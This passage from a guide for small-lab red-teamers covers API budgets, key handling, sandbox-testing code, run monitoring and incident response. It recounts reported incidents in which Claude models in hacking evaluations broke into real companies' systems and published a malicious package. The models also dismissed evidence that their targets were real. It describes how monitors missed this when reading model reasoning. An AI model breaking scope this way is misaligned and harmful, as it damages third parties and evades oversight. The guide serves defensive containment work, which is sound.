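| OpenAI | Hard limit for an organization or project | Blocks requests, with a small possible overrun |
| Anthropic | Customer's own limit for an organization or workspace | Blocks requests |
| Anthropic | Monthly cap for the account's tier | Blocks requests until the next month or a tier increase |
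| Google | Project spend cap | Blocks requests, but with a delay of around 10 minutes |
| Google | Prepaid credit | Stops every key on the billing account |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that spending can continue past the amount a customer enters unless the customer then turns on "Enforce a hard limit". At Anthropic, a limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, such as prompts typed into the web console, but the organization's limit does. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a monthly cap of $500 for the Start tier, which matches the testers' budget.

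Because of Google's delay, a script that spends $8 a minute could exceed its cap by $80 before the block takes effect. Google's *Billing* adds that batch jobs and long agent sessions may exceed it by more. PPC Land reports that one developer's charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes even after the developer had deleted every key.

Monthly limits also reset, so a script left running overnight at the end of November under a $500 limit can spend up to another $500 in December. Prepaid credit avoids this problem if automatic reloading is off. Credit bought from Anthropic expires after a year and is non-refundable, and Google's rules are similar except when an account changes billing plan, so the testers should buy $50 or $100 at a time.

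The best arrangement for two people is prepaid credit without automatic reloading, plus a hard spending limit on a project used only for these tests. They can check that the limit works by setting it to $1 and sending cheap requests until the provider blocks further requests.

A gateway can add a separate budget for each person or experiment. LiteLLM is a free program that holds the real provider keys and gives each user a substitute key with its own limits. This command creates a key that can spend $60 on one model:

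```bash
curl http://127.0.0.1:4000/key/generate \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $LITELLM_MASTER_KEY" \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -d '{"models": ["support-hosted"],
       "max_budget": 60, "rpm_limit": 60}'
```

LiteLLM calculates spending from its own list of prices, so the testers should confirm that it has the right price for a new model. It adds the cost of a request only after the reply arrives, so several simultaneous requests can take a key slightly over budget. Two people who share one project may not need a gateway, but one becomes useful when they run several experiments at once.

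### Runaway conversations, rate limits and retries

Limits in the attack tool stop a faulty test before it uses up the account's budget. Tang and Zheng's runaway model produced 869 turns in one conversation before they stopped it. If the messages were as long as those in the plain five-turn example, that conversation would use about 227 million input tokens, which would cost about $455 at $2 per million without caching.

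In Inspect, the testers can set limits when they start the run:

```bash
inspect eval refund.py --model openai/gpt-6.2-sol \
  --epochs 5 --max-tokens 4000 \
  --message-limit 12 --token-limit 30000 \
  --max-retries 3 --max-connections 4
```

`--epochs 5` runs each prompt five times. `--max-tokens` limits one reply, including its reasoning, while `--token-limit` limits the total input and output in a conversation. Even if all 30,000 allowed tokens were output, a conversation would cost $0.30, so the planned 200 conversations couldn't cost much more than $60. The testers should record a conversation that reaches a limit as unfinished, since the assistant might have leaked something in the next reply.

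Rate limits restrict how many requests or tokens a customer can send each minute, but they do little to protect a small budget. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Fable 5.2 allow 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A script running at those limits would cost $8 a minute and use up $500 in about an hour.

When a script exceeds a rate limit, the provider returns error 429, usually with a `retry-after` header giving the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic also returns 429, but without that header, when an account reaches its tier's monthly cap, and retries fail until access resumes. If the account reaches a spending limit set by the customer, Anthropic normally returns error 400 instead. OpenAI returns 429 for both rate and spending limits, so a script has to read the error code in the message to decide whether to retry.

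Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow. A sudden burst of requests may produce errors even below the normal rate limit, so a large run should start slowly. Batch requests are exempt from this limit.

Retries multiply when several programs each retry failed requests. If the provider's software library, the attack tool and the tester's script each make up to five attempts, one prompt can produce 125 requests. Failed requests may be free (Google doesn't charge for tokens when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error), but a request that times out on the workstation may still finish at the provider and appear on the bill. Testers should let only one program retry, limit its attempts, and increase the wait after each failure.

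### Storing and replacing API keys

Anyone who copies an API key can spend the owner's money until somebody cancels it. The key already stays outside the sandbox, but it can also leak from the workstation through a shared notebook, a code repository or the terminal's history. A file that only its owner can read is a reasonable place for it:

```bash
mkdir -p -m 700 ~/.config/lab
install -m 600 /dev/null ~/.config/lab/openai.key
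nano ~/.config/lab/openai.key
export OPENAI_API_KEY="$(cat ~/.config/lab/openai.key)"
```

The testers paste the key into the editor, so it never appears in a command. The last line makes the key available to programs started from that terminal. Malicious software running under the same account could still read the key, which is another reason to keep its spending limit low.

Each tester should have a separate key. OpenAI added spending figures for individual keys in August 2026, which makes it easier to find out whose script caused a jump in the bill. OpenAI also lets customers restrict a project to certain models and network addresses. The model restriction prevents a typo from sending tests to GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs four times as much as Sol. The address restriction makes a stolen key much less useful, although it can also block testers if their internet provider changes their address.

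Since 19 June 2026, Google's Gemini API has rejected keys that aren't restricted to particular services. Keys created in Google AI Studio are restricted by default.

To replace a key, the testers create a new one, put it in the file, run one cheap request and then cancel the old key. They should do this after each series of tests, and cancel the key immediately if it appears in a log or a public repository. Deleting it from the repository isn't enough, because somebody may already have copied it.

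Short-lived credentials reduce the need for this. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way for a program to exchange proof of its identity for a temporary access token. This method requires an outside identity service, so it suits an organization that already runs one better than it suits two people with a workstation.

### Dividing the $500

The planned check of 40 prompts, with five runs of each, would cost about $5. A conversation with one customer message and one use of Python takes about 4,200 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Adding 500 reasoning tokens for each of the two calls brings the output to 1,600 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each of the 200 conversations costs about $0.024. Running the same check on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $20.

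Most of the budget can therefore pay for attacks written against the hosted model. With the same reasoning, a five-turn conversation costs about $0.19.

| Work | Conversations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | $1 |
| Planned check of 40 prompts | 200 | $5 |
| New five-turn attacks on the hosted model | 1,000 | $194 |
| Five serious prompts, 300 tries each | 1,500 | $37 |
| Cheap judge | 2,720 | $3 |
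| Reserve | | $260 |

The reserve is large because attacks that print the order file cost more and the testers will need to repeat many tests after the shop fixes its code.

### When a local model is cheaper

A local model has no charge per token, but it needs hardware, electricity and somebody's time. The number of conversations at which it becomes cheaper is:

```text
break-even = (hardware + extra staff time)
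             / (API cost per conversation - local running cost)
```

Suppose the workstation draws 500 watts while the model runs, electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and a five-turn conversation without tools takes one minute. The electricity for one conversation then costs about $0.0017. Suppose also that setting up the model takes a day of work worth $400, and that a new 24 GB card costs $2,000. These are round figures for illustration, and local prices could easily change them by a factor of two.

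| Starting cost | Break-even against Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | Break-even against Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| $400, card already owned | 9,400 conversations | 750,000 conversations |
| $2,400, including a new card | 57,000 conversations | 4.5 million conversations |

Using the testers' existing graphics card instead of a mid-range hosted model would save enough to cover the card's set-up cost after about two series of 5,000 conversations. If the alternative were one of the cheapest hosted models, the card would have to run day and night for about 17 months to save that much. Buying a card just to save on API bills makes little sense if a cheap hosted model would do the same job.

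Renting a graphics card avoids the cost of buying one. At 60 conversations an hour, a rented card costs less than Sonnet 5.5 if the rental price is below $2.64 an hour, and less than Haiku 5.5 only if it is below about $0.13. Running several conversations at once raises both break-even prices. Renting is most useful for a model that won't fit on the workstation. *Lab Setup and Environmental Safety* estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 40 GB at 4 bits, and warns against putting sensitive data on the cheaper rental services. Rental services usually charge for idle machines, so the testers should set an automatic shutdown time.

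Staff time may cost more than either option. If the judge flags 5% of 5,000 conversations as successful attacks, someone has to check 250 of them. At two minutes each, that takes more than eight hours and costs about $417 at $50 an hour, compared with $220 to run all 5,000 conversations on Sonnet 5.5. A better judge or fewer near-identical attacks could save more than a cheaper target model.

The testers' earlier reasons for starting with local models still apply, and an eight-hour overnight run on the graphics card they already own costs about 80 cents in electricity.

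## Checking the isolation before a run and watching the run

Before the two testers leave the refund assistant running overnight, they need to check that its sandbox is as closed as they think. Anthropic skipped this check on a set of hacking exercises built by the testing firm Irregular. Neither company knew that the machines were online, and the prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access.

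### The Anthropic–Irregular incidents

In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

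Four of the six runs used a scenario whose fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble connecting to its practice target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

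Anthropic blames the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. It says that checking every connection beforehand, watching the logs during the runs or reading more transcripts could have prevented them or made them less likely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the exercise.

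The low rate of break-ins is not very reassuring, because the connection was open in the affected exercises whether or not a model used it. A connection test would probably have found the fault before the first run. Looking for misuse afterwards meant searching 141,006 runs, and in August Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed. They included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious.

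Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) finds that the models were reckless and explained away evidence that their targets were real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from its run on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

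The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than the models. The models' behaviour made the damage worse, but Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and a small lab can do more about its network than about how a model behaves.

METR has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it had published no findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different subject and is based only on that report. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the evaluations.

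Anthropic has since moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation. It has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify the sandbox before every evaluation.

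### Testing the sandbox from inside

Testers can check their sandbox by running a short program inside it that tries every connection the sandbox should block. A failed connection proves little by itself, because the target may be switched off or somebody may have mistyped its address. Each test therefore needs a control, a similar connection that should succeed.

| Connection to test | Control that should succeed |
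|---|---|
| Public IPv4 address | The same address from the workstation |
| Name lookup | The same lookup from the workstation |
| Public IPv6 address | The same address from the workstation, if it has IPv6 |
| Local network: a test page on the laptop | The same page from the workstation |
| Host ports: a test page on the workstation | The same page from the workstation itself |
| Cloud metadata | The same address from the cloud machine that runs the lab |
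| A test page in a second sandbox | The same page from inside the second sandbox |
| An unlisted site through the proxy | A listed site through the same proxy |

To create the test pages, the testers run `python3 -m http.server 8099` in an empty folder on the laptop and the workstation, and in both sandboxes. They save the following program as `probe.py`, with their own addresses in place of the examples:

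```python
import socket, urllib.request

def tcp(host, port):
    with socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=5) as s:
        s.sendall(b"GET / HTTP/1.0\r\n\r\n")
        return s.recv(12)

def udp(server):   # sends a DNS query for example.com
    query = (b"\x12\x34\x01\x00\x00\x01" + bytes(6) +
             b"\x07example\x03com\x00\x00\x01\x00\x01")
    with socket.socket(socket.AF_INET, socket.SOCK_DGRAM) as s:
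        s.settimeout(5)
        s.sendto(query, (server, 53))
        return s.recv(12)

def page(url):     # goes through the proxy if HTTPS_PROXY is set
    return urllib.request.urlopen(url, timeout=10).status

checks = [
    ("own test page", tcp, "127.0.0.1", 8099),
    ("public IPv4", tcp, "1.1.1.1", 80),
    ("public DNS server", udp, "1.1.1.1"),
    ("name lookup", socket.gethostbyname, "example.com"),
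    ("public IPv6", tcp, "2606:4700:4700::1111", 80),
    ("laptop", tcp, "192.168.1.50", 8099),
    ("workstation", tcp, "192.168.1.20", 8099),
    ("lab0 gateway", tcp, "172.30.0.1", 8099),
    ("cloud metadata", tcp, "169.254.169.254", 80),
    ("second sandbox", tcp, "172.30.0.3", 8099),
    ("unlisted site", page, "https://example.com/"),
    ("listed site", page, "https://pypi.org/simple/pip/"),
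]
for name, check, *args in checks:
    try:
        print(name, "- REPLY" if check(*args) else "- closed, no reply")
    except OSError as error:
        print(name, "- no reply:", error)
```

They run it first on the workstation and then in a sandbox started from the same `compose.yaml` that Inspect uses:

```bash
python3 probe.py
docker compose up -d
docker compose exec -d default python3 -m http.server 8099
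docker compose exec -T default python3 - < probe.py
docker compose down
```

On the workstation, nearly every line should end in "REPLY". In a sandbox with no network, only the line for its own test page should end that way. With the Squid proxy, the line for the listed site should as well.

The program waits for a reply because a connection can open without reaching the destination. METR warns that in one of Hawk's set-ups the proxy accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so a port scan shows every port as open. The error "Network is unreachable" means the sandbox has no route to the address, while a timeout could mean either a working firewall or a target that is down.

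Some controls will fail for harmless reasons. A workstation has no cloud metadata service, and many home connections have no IPv6. The testers should record these lines as untested, not as blocked. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim based on a sandbox can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, a lab that hasn't tested IPv6 can't claim that its sandbox is closed. The packet counters in the testers' nftables table can supply some of the missing evidence, because if the counter for dropped packets rises during a test, the firewall blocked something.

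Testing a single container isn't enough. In the Anthropic incidents, the research model's own machine had no direct internet connection, but the practice machines it was attacking did, and the model reached the internet through them. The testers should therefore also run the program in the container with the imitation courier site, and in the virtual machine if they use one.

The test takes about a minute, which is short enough to run it before every batch. It is essential after an update, a reboot or a restored snapshot, because any of these can reopen a connection. The script that starts Inspect can run the test first and stop if a line shows a reply where none is expected.

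Hawk doesn't run a test like this automatically. METR tells users to read the final configuration before a sensitive run and confirm that it allows only the intended hosts. The testers can print the equivalent configuration with `docker compose config`. Both checks are worth doing, because reading the configuration can reveal a forgotten allowed website and running the test can reveal a rule that doesn't work.

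Anthropic also asks its outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out. It wants close supervision, no internet access and an instruction to the model to stop and report any success. The two testers could ask a model to review their configuration files, which is cheap and carries little risk. They should leave escape attempts to a lab with a spare machine and more experience. Both exercises could miss an unknown flaw in a service that the sandbox is allowed to use, such as OpenAI's package server.

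### Setting a task the model can finish

Anthropic now wants every prompt for a hacking exercise to state which targets and actions are allowed. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim can lead the model to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

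Even a clear instruction does not reliably keep a model in scope. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

An extra instruction would also change the refund assistant being tested. Unless the shop plans to give its live assistant the same instruction, the testers should leave it out and rely on the closed network instead.

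Impossible tasks are dangerous because an agent may look for another way to finish them. The research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the runs in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of work. After losing its target, the model searched for it and reached the public internet. Anthropic later replayed this moment with instructions that let the model end the task if the environment had failed, and the model ended it within four turns every time.

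The testers already try an ordinary refund by hand before each series. For a long run, they should repeat the refund at the end to check that the order file and the courier site are still working. They can also give the assistant a function that passes the customer to a human colleague. This lets the model stop without inventing an answer, and most real support assistants need such a function.

Fictional company names also need checking. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that an invented company name isn't in use, but they missed a little-known website. One model also ended up on another site with a similar name. Irregular now recommends checking names again before every run, because people register new ones all the time.

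Reserved names avoid most of this work. Internet standards set aside the endings `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid`, so nobody can register a site under them. The courier site already uses `courier.test`, and an invented customer can have the address `jane.smith@customer.example`. The same caution applies to package names, because Mythos 5 registered and published a package under a name that had until then existed only in the scenario's documents.

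However, a model may detect from a reserved domain ending that it is in a test. Testers who need a realistic name can register a domain and keep it for as long as anyone uses the scenario.

### Watching from outside the sandbox

Code in the sandbox can change or delete any log stored there, so the records have to be kept elsewhere. The testers have four sources:

| Record | Where it is | Reason to stop the run |
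|---|---|---|
| Blocked connections | Workstation's kernel log | A sudden burst, or any entry from a sandbox that should have no network |
| Proxy requests | Workstation's system journal | A large upload, or an accepted request to an unlisted site |
| Commands, output and replies | Inspect's log | A reply from an outside system, a working key or a real person's data |
| Spending | Provider's account page | A cost well above the pilot's estimate |

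The firewall counts blocked packets but doesn't yet log them. This line, placed just above the rule in the `forward` chain that drops everything else from `lab0`, writes up to five entries a second:

```text
iifname "lab0" limit rate 5/second log prefix "lab0-blocked "
```

The testers can follow the firewall's log entries with `sudo journalctl -kf -g lab0-blocked`. A container with `--network none` never sends a packet for the firewall to log, so its connection attempts appear only in Inspect's record of the code and its errors.

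Irregular explains that such records are hard to monitor in hacking exercises because nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools flag legitimate steps. The harmful behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a reviewer who read only the first few pages of each transcript would have missed it.

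The refund assistant is easier to watch because its code should only open one order file, do some arithmetic and perhaps write a temporary file. A simple script can flag code that uses a networking library, reads other folders, prints environment variables or starts another program. During a red-team test, some of these flags will mark successful attacks, so they should go into the results without stopping the run. The run should stop when the code gets access to something the isolation should have blocked.

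A model can read the transcripts too, but what it flags may depend on what it is shown. Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't. But with the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. A sensible lab would run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person read anything it flags either time.

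For each run, the testers should name one person who receives the alerts and can stop the run without asking anyone. A sandbox with no network can run overnight while that person sleeps. If the sandbox can connect to anything outside the workstation, somebody should be awake, or a script should stop the run automatically. For the riskiest tests, a person can approve each tool call before it runs. METR treats this as a complement to network isolation, because it limits what an agent does as well as where it can connect.

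### When something gets out

CREST's *Cybersecurity Incident Management Guide* (2025) urges organisations of every size to replace improvised responses with structured, repeatable ones. For two people, a page of instructions and one script are enough. The first steps are to stop the run and disconnect the sandbox:

```bash
pkill -STOP -f "inspect eval"
docker pause $(docker ps -q)
sudo ip link set lab0 down
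sudo ip link set lab1 down
```

The first command freezes Inspect, so it sends no more prompts. The second freezes every container, and the others cut off the lab's two outside networks. Freezing is better than stopping the run because Inspect normally deletes its containers, along with any files the agent created, when a run ends. If the sandbox is inside a virtual machine, `virsh suspend` freezes the whole machine. If the agent may have reached the workstation, the testers should also unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi.

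**Preserve the evidence.** The refund sandbox can write only to its temporary folder, which is held in memory, and `docker cp` can't copy such a folder. On a standard container, the host can read it through the `/proc` directory:

```bash
mkdir -m 700 evidence
for id in $(docker ps -q); do
  pid=$(docker inspect -f '{{.State.Pid}}' "$id")
  docker inspect "$id" > "evidence/$id.json"
  docker logs "$id" > "evidence/$id.log" 2>&1
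  sudo tar -C "/proc/$pid/root/tmp" -cf "evidence/$id-tmp.tar" .
done
sudo journalctl --since "2 days ago" > evidence/journal.txt
pkill -INT -f "inspect eval"
pkill -CONT -f "inspect eval"
```

The last two commands cancel the run and then unfreeze Inspect, so that it writes the rest of its log and exits. The testers then copy the `logs` folder into `evidence`. If the container runs under gVisor, its temporary files are kept in gVisor's own memory, where the host can't see them, so the testers have to unfreeze the disconnected container and copy the files with `docker exec` before cancelling the run.

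The second tester can revoke the API keys while the first copies files, since revoking a key destroys no evidence. This should cover every key that the runner, the proxy or the sandbox held, and any the agent found or created. Thieves can use a key quickly. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and spent a substantial amount of credit. The testers should also ask websites to close any accounts the agent opened, because in UK AISI's tests later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online.

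**The lab should notify those affected.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists affected parties among the key participants in incident response. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the organisations on the Monday. A small lab with one incident should be able to write the same day. The message should give the times and time zone, the address the traffic came from, what the agent did, what data it obtained and whom to contact. The testers shouldn't go back into the other system to inspect or repair the damage, since they have no permission to enter it. They should also tell the shop and the model's provider, and get legal advice if the agent obtained personal data.

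Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how to share transcripts, which may contain stolen passwords or working attacks. The testers could agree with the shop beforehand on who may see the logs and who will speak to outsiders.

Next they should search their older logs for the same problem. Anthropic's wider scan first searched for public IP addresses and web addresses, then passed the matches to a model. A small lab could do the same with a text search and an afternoon of reading. The tests shouldn't start again until somebody has found the open route, closed it and run `probe.py` from every machine.

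### Storing results and resetting the lab

Even after a series without incidents, the logs may contain working attack prompts, malicious code and abusive text. The testers should keep the logs on an encrypted disk, in a folder that only the two of them can open and that no cloud service synchronises. They should never run code from the logs on the workstation, even to check whether it works.

The shop needs to know what failed, but it rarely needs every successful prompt. A report can describe the type of attack, give the success rate and include one shortened example. Anthropic similarly published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions but initially held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

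Some material, such as sexual images or text involving children, may be illegal to possess for any reason. If a model produces it, the testers should stop, avoid making or sharing copies, and follow their country's reporting rules.

They should also choose a deletion date before they start, for example 90 days after the shop has fixed the faults. Scores, software versions and a written summary can stay longer. Deleting a file from a solid-state drive doesn't reliably erase it, because the drive may keep old copies in places the operating system can't overwrite. If the logs were encrypted from the start, destroying the encryption key makes every leftover copy unreadable. The deletion list should include backups, virtual machine snapshots, the system journal and files on the laptop. The provider will keep its copies as long as its retention rules allow.

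To reset the lab, the testers remove leftover containers with `inspect sandbox cleanup docker`, restore the clean snapshot and cancel the series' API keys. They also take temporary sites off the proxy's allowlist and shut down the test pages on port 8099. After an incident in which code may have reached the workstation, they should reinstall it instead.
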